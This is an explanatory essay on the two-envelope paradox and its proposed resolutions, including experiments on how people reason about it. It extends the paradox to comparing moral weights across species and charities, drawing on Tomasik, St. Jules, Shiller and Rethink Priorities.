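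The difficulty with this objection is that the two games have identical probabilities. With Clark and Shackel's odds, each pair of amounts is as likely, in each order, as in the original game. A person holding the second envelope can therefore calculate an average gain of 7/12 from taking yours. Only the order in which the envelopes were filled has changed. (In Nalebuff's coin-toss game, by contrast, the probabilities favour the second envelope.) In *Decision Theory, Symmetry and Causal Structure*, a reply to critics, Clark and Shackel argue that how the amounts came about should settle which calculation to use. For the original game, they would group together the two ways of handing out each pair, so that every gain cancels the matching loss.

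Meacham and Weisberg (2003) criticise this choice of grouping in *Clark and Shackel on the Two-Envelope Paradox*. They argue that it already assumes that the envelopes are equally good, and that ordinary decision theory can do without it. The overall gain from swapping is an endless sum of gains and losses, and Norton (1998) had shown in *When the Sum of Our Expectations Fails Us* that such a sum has no definite value. Grouping its terms by the amount in your own envelope seems to favour swapping, grouping them by the amount in the other envelope seems to favour keeping, and grouping them by pairs seems to give zero. The series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … behaves the same way, since you can bracket it to give 0 or 1. So before you look, the theory does not rank the envelopes. Once you look and find $2, only two possibilities remain, their average is well defined, and you should swap.

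It may still seem that if you would want to swap whatever amount you found, you should swap before looking. Chalmers (2002), in *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*, admits that the earlier answer did not explain what is wrong with this step, and gives an example in which it plainly fails. Somebody fills each envelope separately by tossing a coin until it lands heads and putting in 2ⁿ dollars, where n is the number of tosses. The average amount for each envelope is infinite, so whatever finite sum you found in yours, you would prefer the other. But you have no reason to prefer it beforehand, because both envelopes were filled in the same way.

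In Chalmers's final diagnosis, if the averages are finite, it is false that swapping is favourable at every amount. If they are infinite, it may be true, but it does not follow that you should swap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Infinity* gives the same answer. This is the best available reply to Clark and Shackel because it identifies a step that fails instead of pointing to the oddity of infinity. However, Chalmers allows that the step is probably valid in some infinite cases and leaves open which ones. Falk's diagnosis does not apply to this version of the puzzle because nobody misuses a symbol in it.

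### Opening the envelope

Falk worked with fixed amounts both before and after the 2008 paper. In 2006 she and the psychologist Raymond Nickerson published a long analysis of the paradox. According to Burns's *Probabilistic reasoning in the two-envelope problem* (2013), they worked out for several versions of the game whether a player should always trade, always keep, be indifferent, or decide according to the amount in view. In 2009 they concluded that a player should be indifferent while both envelopes are sealed, but that after opening one the choice should depend on the amount and on the player's own probabilities. In the three-pair game, for example, the best rule is to swap unless you find $8, which raises your average winnings from $3.50 to about $4.17, whereas swapping without looking leaves them unchanged.

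Looking in your envelope can help even if you have no prior. Burns describes a strategy from Abbott, Davis and Parrondo (2010), in which you swap at random, with a probability that falls as the amount you find rises. Suppose the envelopes hold x and 2x, and you swap with probability s(x) on seeing x and s(2x) on seeing 2x. Half the time you hold x and a swap gains you x, and half the time you hold 2x and a swap loses you x. Your average gain is therefore (x/2)(s(x) − s(2x)), which is positive if you are more likely to swap the lower amount.

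In three experiments, Butler and Nickerson (2008) tested how well students handle these differences. Burns describes six versions of the game. The first envelope held a random amount between $1 and $100, and a coin toss decided whether the second held double or half that amount. The versions differed in which envelope the student received, whether the student knew which it was, and whether the student opened it. Students who saw the contents said what they would do if they found $1, $20, $40, $60, $80 or $100.

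The best choice differs between these versions. Students who know they have the first envelope should always trade, as Ali should. Students who know they have the second and find $60 should keep it, because the first cannot hold $120 and must hold $30. If they find $40, they should trade. But Butler and Nickerson found that students who saw the amount tended to trade below $50 and keep above it in every version, even when the amount should not have mattered. Few consistently made the best choice. Butler and Nickerson concluded that the students relied on simple rules of thumb and were largely insensitive to the structure of the problem. The $50 rule is correct for someone who knows they have the second envelope, so the students' mistake was to apply it to every version.

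Burns's own experiments suggest that people are more sensitive to the range of possible amounts than this implies. In the first, 160 psychology students imagined opening one of two envelopes and finding $10 or $100. When no envelope could hold more than $200, 80 percent would trade $10 but only 32 percent would trade $100. With no stated limit, the figures were 73 and 56 percent. In a second experiment, Burns also asked for the chance that the opened envelope held the larger amount. About 92 percent of the 198 students in the analysis answered exactly 50 percent, whatever amount they had seen. They accepted the assumption that makes the fixed-amount argument fail, but their choices departed from it because the amount influenced them. Neither set of experiments had students look for the fault in the algebra, so the results do not show whether the double use of a symbol is what misleads people.

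## What does the diagnosis show about comparing moral weights?

In every game so far, you can check the switching argument by writing out the possible amounts in dollars. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing the suffering of animals and other minds, has applied the paradox to decisions that depend on *moral weights*, meaning how much the welfare of one kind of being counts relative to that of another. These decisions may have no common unit like the dollar.

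### One human or two elephants

Tomasik's example comes from an essay of 2013, later revised, on the website Reducing Suffering. Two elephants and a human are about to suffer a temporary pain. You can press a button that spares the human or a button that spares both elephants, but not both buttons. You give even odds to two moral views. On the equal view, every individual counts the same. On the brain-size view, individuals count in proportion to their neurons, and an elephant has a quarter as many as a human. (Tomasik keeps this figure for convenience, although it is out of date. A better estimate gives elephants about three times as many neurons as humans, 98 percent of them in the cerebellum.)

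Suppose you plan to help the human. Helping the elephants would be twice as good on the equal view and half as good on the brain-size view, which averages 5/4, so you should switch. But helping the human is half as good as helping the elephants on the equal view and twice as good on the brain-size view, which also averages 5/4, so you should switch back.

Tomasik credits a writer called DanielLC with noticing, in 2009, that an argument for favouring small brains can be reversed to favour large ones. Carl Shulman suggested the comparison with the envelopes in 2013. Tomasik doesn't mention Falk in the essay, but her complaint about a symbol with two values suggests asking whether "the value of helping the human" names one quantity under both views or two.

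Suppose it names one quantity, H. Then helping the elephants is worth 2H or H/2, the average is 5H/4, and the first calculation is sound. But the value of helping the elephants is four times as great on the equal view as on the brain-size view, so the second calculation equivocates by treating it as a single quantity. If you hold the elephants' value constant instead, the second calculation is sound and the first equivocates. You can't hold both constant, because the two views give different ratios between them.

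| What you hold fixed | Helping the human (equal view, brain-size view) | Helping both elephants (equal view, brain-size view) | Averages (human, elephants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human counts 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 1/2 | 1 and 1.25 |
| One elephant counts 1 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 2 | 2.5 and 2 |
| All three together count 1 | 1/3 and 2/3 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Once you choose a row and keep to it, you stop switching back and forth. But different rows lead to different choices, and noticing the equivocation gives you no reason to prefer one row over another.

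### The missing exchange rate

The comparison is missing a common scale for the two views. Suppose helping the human is worth 1 on the equal view and k on the brain-size view. Helping the elephants is then worth 2 and k/2, respectively. The averages are (1 + k)/2 for the human and 1 + k/4 for the elephants, so it is better to help the elephants if k is less than 2 and the human if k is more than 2.

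The same formulas apply to the envelopes if your envelope replaces the human and the other envelope replaces the elephants. Suppose the envelopes hold $10 and $20. Yours holds $20 when the other holds half as much, and $10 when the other holds twice as much, so k is 20/10, or 2, and swapping is pointless. In Nalebuff's coin-toss game, Ali's amount has the same average whichever way the coin lands, so k is 1 and Ali should swap. You can find k in both games by counting dollars, but Tomasik thinks nothing determines k for two moral views.

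The reason is that a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is according to some view, has no fixed scale. Multiplying all the numbers by 1,000 doesn't change which choices are best according to the view, so the size of the numbers has no meaning outside that view. Scaling the brain-size view's numbers this way gives averages of 500.5 for the human and 251 for the elephants, and Tomasik sees no fact that makes this scaling better or worse than any other.

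Ackermans's test for a safe unit of measurement can't settle whether two moral views share a scale, because applying the test requires outcomes that already have utilities on one scale. The test is whether the unit has the same average value in every case. Ackermans points out that a unit's value may vary harmlessly, as when people reckon in dollars while unsure how much a dollar is worth to them.

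Tomasik contrasts this with uncertainty about facts. Suppose you are sure that only pleasure matters and that you can measure it by the firing of certain neurons. You can create either one happy human or two happy elephants for a minute. You know that the human would score 1, and you think the elephants together would score either 1/2 or 2. The elephants' average score is 1.25, so you should create them. The reverse calculation fails for the same reason as Baba's in the coin-toss game.

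The difficulty arises even within one person's life. Tomasik imagines Jim, who has a largely painless childhood, develops cancer at 23 and suffers for several months before dying. On one view, Jim's happiness outweighed his suffering by ten to one, and on another, the suffering outweighed the happiness by the same ratio. If the happiness is fixed at +10, the suffering is −1 on the first view and −100 on the second, and at even odds Jim's life averages −40.5. If the suffering is fixed at −1, the happiness is +10 or +0.1, and the life averages +4.05. Whether Jim's life comes out good on balance therefore depends on which of his experiences is used as the unit.

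### Human experience as the unit

In 2024 Michael St. Jules argued that there is good reason to hold the human value fixed, because our idea of welfare comes from our own experience. If you learned that you had 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion, you wouldn't conclude that your pain mattered less than you had thought. Theories of consciousness and brain size are attempts to explain something we already know first-hand, and much of our uncertainty about animals is about how far they have the same thing. St. Jules compares this with finding out that ice is water, which would raise your estimate of how much water the world contains but not of how much is in the sea.

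On this account, the elephant case resembles the coin-toss game. The human's value is known and the elephants' value varies, so k is 1 and helping the elephants is the better choice. This reasoning is persuasive if the brain-size view is a hypothesis about how intensely elephants feel, but less so for someone who knows exactly how an elephant's pain feels and still wonders whether to count individuals or neurons. That person has nothing left to learn about the pain, and introspection can't show how much a feeling matters on one moral view compared with another.

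St. Jules also accepts that human experience doesn't provide a single unit. If a given pain is equally likely to matter twice as much or half as much as a given frustrated preference, each is again worth 5/4 of the other on average. St. Jules proposes comparing humans and animals separately for each human reference point, then using another method, such as bargaining, to decide between the results. St. Jules expects animals to keep a substantial weight under every reference point. Suppose that, for any given strength, a chicken is at least half as likely to give you a reason to care at least 1/100 that strong as a human is to give you one at least that strong. The chicken's average weight is then at least 1/2 × 1/100 = 0.005 of the human's. A chicken would make a bad unit because it might have no moral weight, in which case every human would be worth infinitely many chickens.

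The Moral Weights Project at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, combined the results of several theories to estimate how much farmed animals can suffer or feel pleasure compared with humans. In *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, Shiller (2024) concludes that Tomasik's argument largely does not undermine those estimates.

Shiller's "Pinning Problem" resembles the fault Falk described, in which people name an uncertain quantity and then use it as a unit, although its size differs between the possibilities they are considering. The project avoids this by scoring a human at 1 and the absence of any welfare at 0 under every theory. Two fixed points are enough to line up two scales, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. The project also assumes a single moral theory, hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain matter, so brain size matters only as evidence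 of how much an animal feels. One of the project's models included a moral judgment about higher and lower pleasures, but Shiller says removing it would barely change the results.

Shiller also shows that factual uncertainty is not always as easy to handle as Tomasik's neuron example suggests. In one example, an oracle tells you that a donation to a tuberculosis charity does either ten times or half as much good as a donation to a lead-removal charity. If you are sure how much good the lead charity does, the tuberculosis charity does 5.25 times as much on average. But if you are sure about the tuberculosis charity, the lead charity does (1/2)(1/10) + (1/2)(2) = 1.05 times as much on average. The oracle has told you only the possible ratios, so you also need to know which charity's estimate you would revise.

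Critics of the project object that using humans as the unit largely settled its conclusions in advance. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an elephant counts a million times as much as a fruit fly, and that otherwise they count equally. With the fly as the unit, the elephant counts for about 10,001 flies on average. With the elephant as the unit, the fly counts for 0.99 elephants on average. Measuring small animals against large ones therefore leaves the small ones with most of their weight, even if there is a serious chance that they have almost none. Shiller defends using humans as the unit because we know human pain directly, but not a fly's. The estimates are therefore reliable only if this knowledge gives us a fixed amount to measure against.

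For uncertainty between moral theories, Shiller suggests looking for judgments that the theories share. If one theory values only pleasure, and another values pleasure for the same reasons but also values personal autonomy, you can treat pleasure as equally valuable in both. Tarsney takes a similar middle course in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* and looks for classes of theories whose common principles are strong enough to support a comparison. It is hard to see how this would settle the elephant case. The equal view and the brain-size view agree that human pain matters and that elephant pain matters, but you would still need a reason to treat one of those judgments as the fixed point.

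### An alien with the same argument

If humans may use their own experience as the unit, so may anyone else. One critic imagines that a human crew and an alien crew meet in space, and an accident sends a member of each drifting away. Only one can be rescued, and the human is slightly closer. The human crew assumes that moral weight is proportional to neuron count. They think there is a 50 percent chance that aliens have as many neurons as humans, a 25 percent chance that they have a tenth as many and a 25 percent chance that they have ten times as many. The alien's expected moral weight is then 0.5 + 0.025 + 2.5 = 3.025 humans, so they should rescue the alien. The alien crew reasons the same way and wants to rescue the human. According to the critic, both crews should see that their positions are symmetrical and save whoever is closer.

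St. Jules replies that the humans and the aliens have different evidence. Each group knows what its own pain is like and can't pass that knowledge on to the other. People with different evidence can reasonably disagree, and if the disagreement is harmful, they can agree that each side will look after its own kind. If they could share their experiences, their views would become more similar.

This reply works better for pain than for neurons. Neurons can be counted on a common scale, so the crews face an ordinary version of the open-envelope game. The humans' own neuron count is like the sum in the opened envelope, and the odds they give for the aliens' count should depend on it. If their own count is enormous, they should think it less likely that the aliens have ten times as many.

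Another objection extends that point to pain. Imagine someone who remembers no pleasure or pain and has equal reason to help humans or aliens. You could persuade this person to help humans by paying them a penny. The person then has human experiences, adopts them as the unit of measurement, and pays two pennies to help aliens instead. If this would happen whatever the experiences were like, anyone could have predicted the net loss of a penny.

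The results about priors imply that someone who would favour the aliens however bad human pain proved to be can't have started with a prior that treats the two species alike and has finite averages. For example, if human pain could reach at most some level N, then keeping the odds even at N would require alien pain to be able to reach 2N, and the aliens would have deserved priority from the start. St. Jules answers that nobody is in this position, since people feel pain before they theorise about it. That may protect real people from losing the penny, but it doesn't explain why they should give the same odds about alien pain however intense their own is.

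### When a 500-fold advantage loses

People often use a multiplier to argue about where to donate. They claim that charity B does more than 100 times as much good as charity A if some uncertain assumption is true. They conclude that you should choose B, even if it would otherwise achieve nothing, unless you think the assumption has less than a 1 percent chance of being true.

A critic of this reasoning, writing in a debate over global health and animal welfare, gives a counterexample. Charities A and B each independently produce either 1 or 1,000 units of good per dollar, with equal probability. B is 1,000 times as good as A with probability 1/4, equally good with probability 1/2, and a thousandth as good with probability 1/4. The ratio of B to A therefore averages about 250.5, even though the charities are equally good on average. Swapping A and B gives the same average ratio, as it does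 with the envelopes.

The critic then applies the point to moral views. In the critic's example, hedonism has an even chance of being true. If it is true, animal welfare produces 500 units and global health produces 1. If it is false, animal welfare produces 1 and global health produces 1,000, because saving a life also satisfies a person's wish to go on living. Animal welfare produces 500 times as much as global health if hedonism is true, but its average across the two cases is 250.5, about half of global health's 500.5.

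| Assumption about the units | If hedonism is true (animals, health) | If hedonism is false (animals, health) | Averages (animals, health) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic's numbers | 500 and 1 | 1 and 1,000 | 250.5 and 500.5 |
| The same ratios, with global health always worth 1 | 500 and 1 | 0.001 and 1 | about 250 and 1 |
| Suffering equally bad on both views | 500 and 1 | 500 and 1,000 | 500 and 500.5 |

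The second row holds the value of global health fixed, as the multiplier argument requires. The third row is Shiller's variation, in which the rival view gives suffering the same weight as hedonism does but also values human flourishing. Global health still comes out ahead, but by a very small margin.

The criticism succeeds against anyone who multiplies without considering how much global health might be worth on the other view, but it does not show that global health is the better choice. The numbers 500 and 1,000 come from different moral views, and comparing them requires assuming an exchange rate between those views, just as treating the value of global health as fixed does.

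### Deciding without a common scale

Tomasik prefers to avoid such averages. If you are torn between counting a chicken as 2/3 of a human and counting it as 1/10, the average is 0.38. On the same two views, a human is worth 1.5 or 10 chickens, which averages to 5.75 and makes a chicken worth about 0.17 of a human. Tomasik would instead imagine a parliament in which a faction for each view bargains over how to spend your resources.

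Another way out is to give every view the same range, with 0 for the worst possible outcome and 1 for the best. In the elephant case, this produces the last row of the first table and leaves you indifferent. It is like measuring each envelope as a share of the fixed total, but nobody has shown that the two moral views have equal amounts at stake. Tomasik also objects that if you are unsure whether only your own welfare matters or that of all animals, the rule will probably favor selfishness, because you can move your own welfare much further along its range than the world's.

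Avoiding comparisons also causes problems. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* examines the policy of following whichever moral theory you find most probable. In some cases, this policy leads to a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory you give any credence to. Gustafsson finds the same problem in other approaches that avoid comparing theories, including some that rescale them to a standard range or spread.

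The practical work has continued regardless. On 20 May 2026 Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund that divides donations between global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. Rethink Priorities accepts that these causes "don't share a common unit of measurement" and scores each option separately under 14 worldviews, which combine moral and factual assumptions with an attitude to risk. It then assigns each worldview a probability and uses all the worldviews to set the allocation. Counting the distant future produces enormous numbers that could determine the whole allocation. Some of the worldviews ignore the distant future altogether, which helps to prevent this.

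The dispute over animals also arises within the worldviews. A commenter objected that the donor questionnaire lets people say that only humans matter, but that its next lowest option counts a shrimp at 0.1 percent of a human. Someone who weights animals by neuron count would put the figure near one in a million, a thousand times lower. Rethink Priorities replied that the questionnaire is a simplification and that donors with detailed views can enter their own weights in an advanced mode.
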